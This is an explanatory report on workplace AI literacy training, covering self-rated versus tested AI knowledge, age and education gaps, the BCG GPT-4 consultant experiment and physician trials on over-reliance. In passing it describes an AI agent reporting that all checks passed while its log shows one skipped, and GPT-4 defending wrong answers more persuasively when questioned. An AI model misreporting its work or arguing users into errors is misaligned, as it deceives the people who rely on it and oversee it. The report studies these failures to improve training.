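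Some questionnaires about people's habits, rather than their knowledge, do predict performance. One 13-question scale covers whether people verify AI output, want to understand it and reflect on their use of it. According to Verí, people who scored higher checked claims more often and judged their truth more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based tool. It may be better to ask staff whether they look up sources than how much they know.

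### What an employer should measure before and after a course

A low self-rating is good evidence that a person does not feel confident about AI or familiar with its vocabulary, which can help an employer decide how to pitch a course or whom to reassure. The rating is weak evidence that the person knows less than their colleagues, and it does not show whether they would accept a wrong answer from an AI tool.

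Self-ratings are an even worse way to judge whether a course worked. After a day of AI training, participants may rate themselves higher because the terms now sound familiar, or lower because they have discovered how much they didn't know. A short briefing may also make people overconfident, as researchers suspected it did in a trial with consultants.

An employer is better off using tasks from the job. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example gives each claims handler 20 draft decisions, 14 of them right and six wrong, and records which ones they accept. The results for one handler might look like this:

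| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts accepted (over-reliance) | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Right drafts rejected (under-reliance) | 1 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Total errors | 5 | 7 |

The course made this handler more suspicious of drafts but no better at telling correct ones from wrong ones. A quiz containing only wrong drafts would have made the course look like a success. Whether the added suspicion is an improvement depends on how much harm comes from accepting a wrong draft and how much from rejecting a correct one, so the employer should count the two errors separately.

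The drafts after the course should be new but equally difficult, or the handlers may remember the answers. To keep the comparison fair, half the staff can start with one set and half with the other. If the employer delays the course for some people chosen at random, it can also see how much staff would have improved without it. Asking each handler to estimate how many drafts they judged correctly takes a few seconds and shows whether their confidence matches their results.

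If the course is meant to teach general knowledge, a short published test such as the 12-question AICOS can supplement these tasks, although its norms come from German-speaking adults and it has no established pass mark for any job. Employers whose staff supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files or running programs, will have to write more of their own exercises. Verí found no validated test for individuals that covers the full range of skills needed to supervise agents, from limiting an agent's access to checking that it did what it reported. An employer could, for example, give staff an agent's report that all its checks passed, along with a log showing that it skipped one, and see who looks at the log.

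## How AI knowledge and training differ by age and education

Qian and colleagues recommended different AI training for transportation professionals under and over 40, but their main analysis covered only 270 people. Much larger surveys from 2025 and 2026 support part of their reasoning. Older adults have heard less about AI than younger adults, use it less and rate their knowledge of it lower, though whether they actually know less is less clear. Education may matter more, because people with degrees use AI more and score higher on tests of AI knowledge.

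### Awareness and use

In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults from a panel that it recruits at random.

| Age | Have heard a lot about AI | Have heard a lot about chatbots | Use chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 66% | 66% |
| 30–49 | 52% | 52% | 61% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 35% | 42% |
| 65 and over | 36% | 20% | 23% |

Nearly everyone had heard of AI in general, but 30% of people aged 65 and over had heard nothing about chatbots such as ChatGPT.

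The decline with age is steeper in Europe. In 2025, 64% of people in the EU aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI in the previous three months, against 7% of those aged 65 to 74, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026). But much of young people's lead comes from schoolwork. The Brussels Times' *AI use in young Europeans surges, widening gap with older generations* (2026) reports that 39.3% of 16- to 24-year-olds used generative AI for formal education, against 9.4% of everyone aged 16 to 74. The shares who used it for work were 15.8% and 15.1%. Many people under 25 have no job, so the rate among young workers must be higher than 15.8%.

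The age gap was also small among US workers in October 2024, when 17% of those under 50 and 13% of those aged 50 or over did at least some of their work with AI (Lin and Parker, 2025, *Workers’ exposure to AI*). Industry is probably a better guide to a worker's AI use than age, since daily use varies widely between industries in Gallup's figures.

Differences by education are larger and may be growing. In the EU, 49% of people with high education had used generative AI, compared with 26% of those with medium education and 22% of those with low education. Euronews (2026) reports that highly educated people were the heaviest users in every EU country analysed except Ireland. Among US workers with at least a bachelor's degree, the share doing some of their work with AI rose from 20% in 2024 to 28% in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review (2025). Among workers with less education, it rose from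 13% to 16%, so the gap grew from 7 to 12 percentage points.

Some of that gap reflects people's jobs more than their knowledge. Lin and Parker found that 63% of AI users had jobs that involve data processing, against 42% of non-users. Among workers who did not use AI, 44% of those with a degree thought it could do at least some of their work, twice the share among those without one. Not using chatbots may be a sensible choice in some jobs, such as roofing.

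### Self-rated knowledge and the Italian survey

About three in ten US adults under 30 told Pew that they were extremely or very confident using chatbots, compared with 6% of those aged 65 and over. These shares include adults who never use a chatbot. Dividing by the share who do use one gives roughly 45% of users under 30 and 26% of users aged 65 and over, which reduces the ratio between the age groups from about five to less than two.

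Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults between May and August 2025 for *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*. Of these, 1,533 had used a generative AI chatbot in the past year. Respondents said how much they agreed with six statements about AI language tools, such as "I feel prepared to use language technologies" and "I can recognize errors in language technologies".

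The researchers also used regression, a statistical method, to compare people of different ages while adjusting for gender, education, income, region and whether they had any AI training, including self-teaching. The table gives the results for chatbot users, converted to a scale from 1 to 5.

| Age | Average self-rating | Gap from ages 18–34 | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 3.36 | – | – |
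| 35–54 | 3.31 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 55–64 | 3.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 65 and over | 2.78 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Self-ratings fall gradually with age up to 64 and sharply after that. The adjustment accounts for about a quarter of the gap at 65 and over, but none of the small gap at 55 to 64.

Nobody yet knows how much of the rest comes from occupation or from how people use chatbots. Savoldi and colleagues recorded each person's professional field but did not analyse it, and their model of self-ratings does not include how often or for what purposes people used the tools. Use probably explains some of it. The typical user aged 65 or over had tried three of 24 possible activities, compared with six among users under 55, and people who had tried more activities tended to rate themselves higher (a correlation of 0.29). The researchers have published their data, so others could check both explanations.

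Many people over 65 have retired, so the sharp drop mostly concerns people employers will never train. Among working-age people, the largest gap is about 0.15 points on a scale with a range of four points.

The sample is far from typical of Italy. People chose to take part after seeing the survey on social media, in messaging groups or in newspapers, and 69% of them were graduates, compared with about 15% of the population. Eighty percent had used a chatbot in the past year, whereas Eurostat found that only 20% of people in Italy had used generative AI in the previous three months. The different time periods cannot plausibly explain this difference. Reweighting the sample by age, gender and region barely changed the 80%, so it did not correct the problem. Older people who answer an online survey about AI are probably unusually interested in it, so the real age gap is probably larger.

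Savoldi and colleagues also write that older users rely on chatbots the most for factual information but are the least equipped to evaluate AI output critically. The survey supports the claim about reliance but not the one about critical evaluation, because nobody tested whether older users could spot a false answer.

### Tested knowledge

Age can matter much less when researchers do test people. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* gave 514 adults the AICOS test and found a correlation of 0.01 between age and score. A correlation measures only a steady trend, so it might miss a drop among only the very oldest people. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI knowledge declines throughout working life.

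People with an academic degree scored higher on average than those without one (31.0 points versus 26.9). Given the spread of scores within each group, a randomly chosen graduate would outscore a randomly chosen non-graduate about 65% of the time. The researchers advise caution about these comparisons because the test is new. A Rutgers University survey of nearly 4,800 Americans in late 2024 also found that people with more education knew more about AI, according to Megan Schumann of the university's communications office. In a nine-question Pew Research Center quiz from May 2023, which was only partly about AI, the median score was six for people with a bachelor's degree, five for those with some college and four for those with less education, IT-Online (2023) reported.

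By contrast, younger people did better when YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans in April 2026 what "LLM" stands for. Sixty percent of Generation Z (people born from about 1997) knew that it means "large language model", compared with 44% of Millennials and 18% of Baby Boomers (born between 1946 and 1964). Even among daily AI users, only 41% knew.

Younger people may rate themselves higher partly because using AI has raised their confidence more than their knowledge. Rutgers researchers surveyed 5,154 US adults in July 2026. One of them, Ognyanova, concluded that use seems to raise confidence "considerably faster than it increases knowledge", according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

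Self-ratings may also hide the difference by education. Among the Italian chatbot users, graduates rated themselves only 0.02 points higher than similar non-graduates, a negligible difference. The Italian survey and the AICOS study covered different people in different languages, so the comparison is only suggestive. But an employer who chose trainees by asking employees how much they know might send too many older employees to training and overlook less educated ones who feel as confident as everyone else.

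### An experiment with less and more educated adults

Less educated people may know less about AI and still gain more from using it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,174 people in Argentina aged 25 to 45. The 520 people in the less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of any later degree, while the 654 in the more educated group had completed more than half of one.

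Each participant read an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or a home appliance store. They had to study a report containing text, a figure and a table, then write a reply that answered three questions about the problem and proposed a solution. The researchers randomly chose some participants to receive a brief tutorial on using an AI assistant, and the assistant itself, which was built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and already had the report. Participants could earn up to about $18 in gift cards for good work.

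After sending the reply, everyone answered three more questions without AI. One asked them to explain the root cause of the problem, and the other two tested whether they understood the figure and remembered a fact from the report.

The researchers measured scores in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. A lead of one standard deviation typically puts the average member of the higher-scoring group ahead of about 84% of the other group. A score of zero is the average for less educated people who worked without AI.

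| | Main task, no AI | Main task, with AI | Later questions, after working without AI | Later questions, after working with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 | 0 | 0.17 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The assistant helped both groups, but it helped less educated people more, closing about three-quarters of the gap on the main task. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it. The researchers estimate that 13% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the true benefit is probably somewhat larger.

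Most of the benefit disappeared once people lost access to the assistant. Less educated people who had used AI did slightly better on the later questions than those who had not. But the gap between the education groups was still 0.20, and the apparent narrowing from 0.30 could easily be due to chance.

### Why a smaller gap in output is not a smaller gap in knowledge

Suppose one planner working alone would score 4 out of 10 on a report and another would score 7. An AI assistant writes a draft that would score 8, and both submit it. The gap between their scores falls from three points to zero, although neither has learned anything. The next draft contains a serious error and would score only 3. The stronger planner notices the error, discards the draft and writes a report that scores 7, while the weaker one submits the draft. The gap is now four points, one more than without AI.

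Among participants in Argentina who used the AI assistant, 64% pasted its text in full into their final reply, and less educated people were 10 percentage points more likely to do so. More educated people gave it more detailed instructions and were somewhat more likely to work through the problem in a structured way.

Cruces and colleagues also compared people with access to the assistant by how much help they requested and how long they spent on the task. Among those who requested a lot of help, fast and slow workers scored about the same on the main task, but the slower group scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on the later questions. Participants chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have been more conscientious, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for education, age, gender, employment and work experience.

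Even the later questions tested participants on one business problem they had read about minutes earlier, not on AI knowledge. The experiment also used a task that the assistant could do well, so it does not show whether less educated people would be more likely to accept a wrong answer. Because everyone with the assistant also received the tutorial, the results cannot separate the effect of that small amount of training from the effect of the tool.

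### Who gets training

AI training was rare among workers in the United States in October 2024, and Lin and Parker found that differences by age and education were "very modest" at most. About half of workers (51%) had taken a class or extra training in the previous year, and 24% of those said that some of it was about AI, which comes to about 12% of all workers.

The differences are larger between ranks, and between frequent and infrequent users of AI. PwC (2025) surveyed nearly 50,000 workers worldwide and found that 72% of senior executives had the learning and development resources they needed, compared with 51% of non-managers. In the same survey, 75% of daily users of generative AI had those resources, compared with 59% of infrequent users (HR Dive, 2025). Senior executives are usually older than the people they manage, so unequal access by rank does not necessarily put older workers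 at a disadvantage.

PwC's 2026 survey found that the share of workers with the learning resources they need had fallen to 51%. The survey sorts workers by their AI capabilities and by how scarce their skills are. The largest group, which PwC calls the "engine room", makes up 56% of the sample and does much of the day-to-day work. Only two in five of its members have the resources they need, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *PwC study* (2026). For the overall figure to be 51%, about 65% of the other workers must have them.

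None of these PwC figures is specific to AI training, and workers judged for themselves what they needed. Even so, an employer that concentrates resources on its most capable people may see them leave. Nearly three in ten of the workers PwC calls "front-runners", who combine strong AI capabilities with highly valued skills, said they were very likely to change employers within a year, compared with 19% of all workers.

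### Whether voluntary courses widen the gap

A voluntary course can widen or narrow the knowledge gap between staff, depending on who attends and how much they learn. Suppose 60% of the better-informed staff attend but only 30% of the others, and everyone who attends gains 10 points on a test. The average rises by 6 points in the better-informed group and 3 in the other, so the gap grows by 3 points. If the less-informed attendees instead gain 25 points because they have more to learn, their group's average rises by 7.5 points and the gap shrinks by 1.5.

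Attendance at voluntary AI courses is likely to be unequal, because people who see no use for a tool are unlikely to sign up for a course on it. In Italy, 76% of people who did not use chatbots had no AI training, compared with 51% of users. When Eurostat asked non-users for their main reason for not using generative AI, 64% said they had no need for it and only 14% said they were unsure how to use it. In Pew's survey, about seven in ten non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year.

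But training and use may be linked partly because training turns people into users. Savoldi and colleagues found that about 40% of the non-users in their study either did not know about chatbots or did not know how to use them, and 70% of that group said they would be more likely to start if they had support in understanding and using chatbots.

The Argentine experiment offers more direct evidence that interest in AI training need not depend on education when the offer is easy to accept. At the end, the researchers offered people who had worked without AI a chance to see the tutorial and try the assistant. Sixty-one percent of the less educated group and 63% of the more educated group were interested. This was a short tutorial offered to people already sitting at a computer, so attendance at a two-day course might be less equal.

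The evidence that training goes disproportionately to senior staff and existing AI users is better than the evidence that it goes disproportionately to young or educated staff. To find out whether its own course widens the gap, an employer would need to test all staff before and after the course, including those who don't attend. Testing only attendees would miss the difference in attendance.

### Separate courses for older workers

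The case for teaching older workers separately rests largely on opinions and stated preferences. *AI Literacy Education for Older Adults* (2025) describes a survey of why older adults want to learn about AI, what gets in their way and how they prefer to learn. Some of the survey's questions concern living independently and managing conditions such as diabetes, so it is of limited use for planning a course for engineers in their fifties.

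*The chasm between anticipated AI shake-ups and current practices* (McNamara, 2026) reports a survey by the software company Amplitude in which 4% of workers aged 55 to 64 trusted AI over their own judgement, compared with almost a third of those aged 18 to 24. Amplitude's Mark Drasutis argues that a single course for everyone is often the wrong starting point. He thinks younger staff need guidance on rules and context, while senior staff need low-stakes practice and examples from their own field.

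If those answers reflect how people behave, younger workers may be more likely to rely on AI too much, and older workers too little. But an experienced engineer who trusts their own judgement over a chatbot's may well be right. Neither the survey of older adults nor Amplitude's compared a separate course for older workers with a mixed-age one. A test could randomly assign older workers to one or the other, with the same content and teaching time, and compare how often each group trusts AI when it is wrong and rejects it when it is right.

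Age is a poor basis for dividing a training class. Italian chatbot users in their twenties and fifties rate themselves almost the same, and AICOS scores do not vary with age. It would be better to divide the class by results from a draft-checking exercise.

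## Consultants who did worse after a short briefing on GPT-4

In 2023, a group of management consultants spent half an hour learning to use GPT-4, then the most capable large language model available. Their instructors warned them that it could fail at reasoning. When the consultants used it on a business problem that it tended to get wrong, 60.0% found the right answer, compared with 70.6% of colleagues who used GPT-4 without the briefing and 84.5% of those who worked without AI.

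Newer models have surpassed GPT-4, so these scores are out of date. The experiment still matters to anyone planning AI training because it tested a briefing as well as the tool.

### Three groups and two tasks

Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a global consultancy, ran the experiment with researchers from several universities. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) described it in a working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, and the journal *Organization Science* published a revised version in March 2026.

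The 758 participants were junior consultants who volunteered, about 7% of BCG's staff at their level. They had good reason to try hard, because taking part counted towards their annual bonus and BCG told managers who the top fifth were.

The researchers assigned 385 people to a task about shoes and 373 to a task about a clothing company. Everyone first did a similar exercise without AI to measure their starting skill. Within each task, the researchers then randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a briefing. Only the comparison between the two GPT-4 groups tests the briefing.

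The shoe task had 18 questions about inventing and launching a new product. Among other things, participants had to propose at least ten ideas, divide the market into customer groups and write a press release. Three business students graded each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of work well from simple instructions.

In the clothing task, participants had up to an hour to advise the chief executive of a fictional company called Kleding on which of its three brands (men's, women's or children's) to invest in to increase revenue. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews pointed to a different brand than the spreadsheet alone did. BCG consultants marked each recommendation right or wrong, and graders scored how well each participant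 argued for their choice, whether or not it was right.

### GPT-4 helped on one task and misled people on the other

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe task: average quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe task: questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Clothing task: right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Clothing task: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
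| Clothing task: quality of argument (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

GPT-4 users did much better on the shoe task, and the briefing added a small further improvement that is unlikely to be due to chance. On the clothing task, the two GPT-4 groups together were right 65% of the time, 19 percentage points less often than people without AI. BCG describes the same result as 23% worse performance, because 19 points is about 23% of the 84.5% scored by people without AI.

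Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the uneven boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly a "jagged technological frontier". AI can do one task well and fail at another that seems equally hard to a person. Both tasks in the study resembled ordinary consulting work, and nothing about the clothing task suggested that GPT-4 would fail at it.

The researchers deliberately revised the clothing task several times until GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. They found it difficult to devise a problem that GPT-4 would get wrong but consultants could reliably solve. The 19-point drop therefore shows how people responded when the tool was wrong on a single problem. It does not measure how often AI misled consultants in their normal work.

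GPT-4 also made wrong answers harder to spot. Among people who chose the wrong brand, those without AI averaged 5.3 for quality of argument, and GPT-4 users scored roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points more, or about 7. Correct notes by people without AI scored 6.0. The figures are rough because only 20 people without AI were wrong, but a manager who judged the notes by their arguments could easily have preferred a wrong one.

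Skill gave only limited protection. Participants who had solved the earlier exercise were about 11 percentage points more likely to solve the clothing task. But Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023) report in *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*, BCG's own account of the experiment, that the top performers on that exercise still did 17% worse with GPT-4 than without it.

### What the briefing contained

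Candelon and colleagues describe the briefing as a crash course of about 30 minutes. Participants heard advice on how to use GPT-4, saw that advice applied to a sample task, and then practised using GPT-4 on the exercise they had just finished without it.

People assigned to the clothing task also learned about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 to solve problems. They saw an example of it failing at reasoning, and the trainers cautioned them against relying on it heavily for such tasks. The briefing is usually described as an overview of "prompt engineering", or how to word requests, which leaves out this warning. The warning is the most important part for AI literacy because it concerned the same weakness that the clothing task exploited.

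### Whether the briefing did harm

The briefed group scored lowest, with 75 of 125 people answering correctly, against 84 of 119 in the group that used GPT-4 without a briefing. The gap is 10.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the briefing's true effect could be anything from a benefit of about one point to a loss of more than 20.

The researchers calculated that if the briefing had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 8% to 10% of the time, depending on which other factors they adjusted for. The usual standard for a reliable result is below 5%. Candelon and colleagues write that briefed participants did "considerably worse", which is true of this sample but too strong as a conclusion about such briefings in general.

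A much safer conclusion is that the briefing did not help, because a result like this would have been very unlikely if the briefing had greatly reduced over-reliance. Both GPT-4 groups also did worse than the group without AI by more than chance would explain.

A larger trial could settle whether the briefing did harm. It would need a little over 300 people in each group, more than twice as many as BCG had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with a newer model.

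### Why it might have backfired

If the harm was real, overconfidence is one possible cause. Candelon and colleagues wondered whether the training made participants trust their ability to use GPT-4 too much. But neither account of the experiment reports how confident participants were, so this remains a guess.

There is better evidence that briefed people relied on GPT-4 more. They finished the clothing task almost five minutes sooner than the unbriefed GPT-4 users, a statistically reliable difference. They had no obvious reason to hurry, since BCG rewarded quality and not speed.

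Dell'Acqua and colleagues also measured how much of GPT-4's text people kept in their answers. They compared each answer with the most similar reply in that person's chat and counted the character changes needed to turn one into the other. A score of 1 meant an exact copy. The most common average score was about 0.87, which someone could reach by changing a few words. High scores were more common among people who had received the briefing.

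The researchers offer two explanations. Briefed people may have written better requests, improved the replies over several rounds and had good reason to keep the result. Or the briefing may have made them trust GPT-4 more and think less for themselves. The data do not show which explanation is right. The researchers measured copying only on the shoe task, where people who kept more of GPT-4's text tended to get higher grades. Nobody has shown that briefed people copied more on the clothing task, though their shorter times suggest they did.

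The practice session might also have weakened the warning. Participants tried GPT-4 on a problem they had already worked through, and if its answer looked good, that may have persuaded them more than a trainer's caution. The published accounts do not report how well GPT-4 did in the practice session.

Everyone in the briefed group received both the prompting advice and the warning, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The warning might have helped a little while the prompting advice did more harm. Researchers could find out by giving some people only the warning, some only the advice, some both and some neither.

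Candelon and colleagues caution that their result does not mean all training is ineffective. They think effective training will probably have to address the biases that lead people to rely too much on AI. The briefing also lasted only half an hour, and researchers have since tested much longer courses with physicians.

Before the tasks, the researchers asked participants how often they used ChatGPT and how familiar they were with prompting and with how large language models work. They used the answers to adjust their results, but did not report whether people who claimed more knowledge were better at avoiding GPT-4's mistake. They may be able to check this with the data they already have. Such self-ratings are weak evidence of knowledge, but the comparison would still be useful.

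### How some consultants avoided the error

Researchers later reanalyzed the 2023 data, using the chats of the 244 people who had used GPT-4 on the clothing task to group them by how they worked. "Self-automators" handed most of the work to GPT-4, "cyborgs" went back and forth with it throughout, and "centaurs" did the core analysis themselves and used GPT-4 for supporting tasks such as drafting the note.

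Centaurs avoided being misled by GPT-4's confident mistakes because they kept control of the analysis, according to Fortune (2026). Cyborgs sometimes asked GPT-4 to check its own work, and its justification of a wrong answer convinced some of them. The MIT Sloan School of Management describes a related analysis of 72 of the consultants, in which GPT-4 often responded with more persuasion when they questioned its suggestions.

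Participants chose how to work, so the centaurs may have been better analysts to begin with. But their approach could plausibly help, because consultants who have read the interviews and chosen a brand themselves can compare that choice with GPT-4's recommendation, while those who only ask GPT-4 whether it is sure get another answer from the same source.

Employers could also build such a pause into the software. MIT Sloan suggests showing users how uncertain an answer is, or asking them a few questions before they start chatting with the AI. On the clothing task, the software might have asked people to name a brand and give a reason from the interviews before opening the chat, though the experiment did not test this.

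### How quickly lessons about weak points go out of date

A course that taught people in 2023 to distrust GPT-4 on problems like Kleding's could be wrong about the tools they use now. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* acknowledges that a new model may be able to do any given task that earlier ones couldn't. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on AI and human performance, concludes that the best models have broadly overtaken documented human experts on well-defined tasks with checkable answers. A business case that takes 38 minutes and has one right answer sounds like such a task.

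The review also finds that AI is still better at some tasks than others, and that people remain ahead in areas such as working reliably over long projects and judging how likely they are to be right. Employees therefore still need to know where their tools fail, but they may check the wrong things if they rely on a list of failures from last year.

An outdated warning about AI errors can waste money. Suppose an insurer's AI assistant gets 30% of a certain type of claim wrong, each error costs $200 and each check costs $10. Skipping a check carries an expected loss of $60 (0.30 × $200), so a course rightly tells staff to check every draft. An update then cuts the error rate to 3% and the expected loss to $6. Staff who still follow the course spend $10 to save $6, and they may also reject correct drafts out of habit. If an error costs $5,000, however, the expected loss is still $150 and they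 should keep checking. Staff who learn to weigh the cost of an error against the cost of a check can adjust when the error rate changes.

As tools improve, their remaining weaknesses also become harder to discover. If 30% of drafts contain a mistake, someone who carefully checks nine drafts has about a 96% chance of finding one. If only 3% do, they would need to check 99 drafts for a 95% chance. An employee who tries a new model on ten cases and sees no errors has learned very little about whether it makes rare ones.

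*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) proposes "frontier recognition", or knowing when a tool is likely to fail, as a new professional skill. The skill will probably last only if people learn how to find weak points instead of memorising them. A team could keep a set of past cases with known answers, including some where a crucial detail is easy to miss, and rerun the whole set whenever the supplier changes the model. Candelon and colleagues similarly recommend a standing "lab" where a company tests what new models can do.

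Knowing that a well-written answer may be wrong should also stay useful as long as models can write persuasively. But the consultants' results show that hearing this once is not enough. A trainer could have people solve a case themselves, then show them a polished wrong answer and ask them to find the evidence against it in the original documents. The trainer could reuse this exercise, but would need to replace the case when new models start getting it right.

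## Three trials with physicians trained in AI

Physicians in Pakistan who had taken an AI course diagnosed written test cases far better with ChatGPT than without it. They did clearly worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors, and better when an on-screen warning showed which advice to doubt. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), and colleagues found this in three randomised trials, the first of which began in December 2024. The trials provide good evidence about the effects of using ChatGPT, but almost none about the effects of the course, because every participant had taken one.

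### The course and the test cases

In the first two trials, the course lasted 20 hours, 40 times as long as the briefing for BCG's consultants. It covered what large language models can do, how to word requests and how to evaluate the output critically. According to LUMS, physicians also learned to recognise when the AI gets things wrong. To enter any of the three trials, physicians needed at least 10 hours of structured training on ChatGPT or a similar model, including hands-on practice.

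In each trial, physicians had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes, which are short written cases that describe a patient. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), the registration of the first trial, describes the scoring. For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses and listed the findings for and against each one. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders awarded points for every part without knowing which group a physician was in. The final diagnosis earned at most two points, so a physician could choose the wrong disease and still score fairly well by weighing the evidence carefully.

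| | First trial | Second trial | Third trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 58 | 44 | 72 |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | ChatGPT-5.1 |
| What both groups had | AI training | AI training and the model's advice | AI training and the same advice, wrong in three of six cases |
| What only one group had | The model | Errors in three of the six cases | Warnings about the advice |
| Difference in average score | +27.5 points | −14.0 points | +7.6 points |
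| Margin of error | 22.8 to 32.2 | −19.7 to −8.3 | 1.4 to 13.9 |

### The first trial: physicians with and without the model

In the first trial, one group could consult GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, alongside their usual resources. The other group could use any resource, including the research database PubMed and Google without its AI summaries, except large language models, according to *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva.

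*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that physicians with the model averaged 71.4% and those without it 42.6%. Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case. The model helped physicians write fuller lists of evidence, and their final diagnoses also became more accurate, by 34.3 points according to AcademicJobs' *Cheap AI Chatbots Transform Medical Diagnoses in Low-Resource Areas*.

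GPT-4o working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The physicians must have missed some of the help it could give, either by rejecting good suggestions or by never asking the right question. But they beat the model in 31% of cases, which Qazi says involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seems to have missed. A clinic that let the model work alone might raise its average score but do worse for patients like these.

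LUMS concludes from the trial that training in how to evaluate AI output is essential. That may be true, but the trial didn't test it, because both groups had taken the course. The course added nothing if untrained physicians with GPT-4o would also have scored 71%, but it accounted for most of the benefit if they would have scored 50%.

### Why a US trial cannot stand in for an untrained group

An earlier American trial seems to offer the missing comparison. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4 in late 2023. They gave the physicians no training in how to word requests, and 29 of the 50 had never used such a model or used one less than once a month. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. The margin of error on the difference runs from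 a loss of four points to a gain of eight. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

Trained physicians in Pakistan gained 27.5 points from using a model, while untrained physicians in the United States gained two. The course may not explain the whole difference, because the American physicians scored 74% without any AI, compared with 42.6% in Pakistan, and so had much less room to improve.

A lower starting point does not explain everything. In Pakistan, physicians using the model closed about 70% of the gap in performance between physicians without it and the model alone. In the United States, they closed about 11%. Training might explain the difference, but so might the newer model used in Pakistan or the extra year physicians everywhere had to get used to chatbots. Physicians who are less sure of their own answers may also accept more advice, whether or not they have taken a course. People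 who finish a 20-hour AI course are probably also keener on AI than those who answer an email about a one-hour study.

The task matters too. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes another trial, in which GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores on cases about managing patients by 6.5 points (margin of error 2.7 to 10.2).

Goh and colleagues suggest that training in wording requests might help physicians get more from a model. In their trial, physicians who used the model more than once a month gained five points from it and the others gained nothing, but the margin of error for the regular users runs from a loss of seven points to a gain of 16. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test why physicians failed to match the model. They may have worded requests badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first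 impression. A course on wording requests would address only the first problem.

### The second trial: errors in half the cases

In the second trial, in the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues let all 44 physicians consult GPT-4o's recommendation on each case. For 22 of them, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to spot them, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

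Physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The effect on the final choice of diagnosis was slightly larger. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 90.5% of these choices were correct with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

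These averages understate the effect of a bad recommendation because they include the three cases where both groups had the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on each flawed case was about 28 points. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss was probably larger still among physicians who read the advice.

Twenty hours of training, including practice in evaluating AI output, clearly did not make physicians immune to bad advice, but it may have protected them to some degree. The trained physicians lost 28 points on a flawed case, and the trial does not show whether untrained physicians would have lost the same amount or more, perhaps 40 points.

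### Whether the second trial shows automation bias

The researchers Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the second trial shows the effect of false information rather than automation bias. Automation bias is specific to machines, but a physician might do just as badly after reading a colleague's mistaken note or an error in a textbook. To show that the machine mattered, the trial's researchers would have had to present the same errors to some of the physicians as a human's opinion and compare the results.

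Physicians could also have lost points without believing any of the errors. The comparison group had good advice on all six cases, while the other group had it on only three. Suppose physicians score 55% on a case by themselves and 85% with good advice. A physician who recognises bad advice and ignores it will still score 55%, 30 points below a colleague who had good advice.

The first trial suggests that this could account for much of the result. Trained physicians without the model scored 27.5 points lower than those with it, almost the same as the 28-point drop that the flawed cases seem to have caused. The match may be a coincidence, since the two trials took place at different times with different physicians. A third group that worked without AI would have settled the question.

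Qazi and colleagues' registration defines the strength of automation bias as the gap in scores between the two groups. The trial found automation bias by that definition, but the definition assumes that automation bias causes the gap, which Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute. A better reply to them is that the advice was optional, the errors were detectable and the physicians had other resources, so anyone who adopted an error had the means to catch it. Adopting an error would then be over-reliance, though its cause might not be automation bias.

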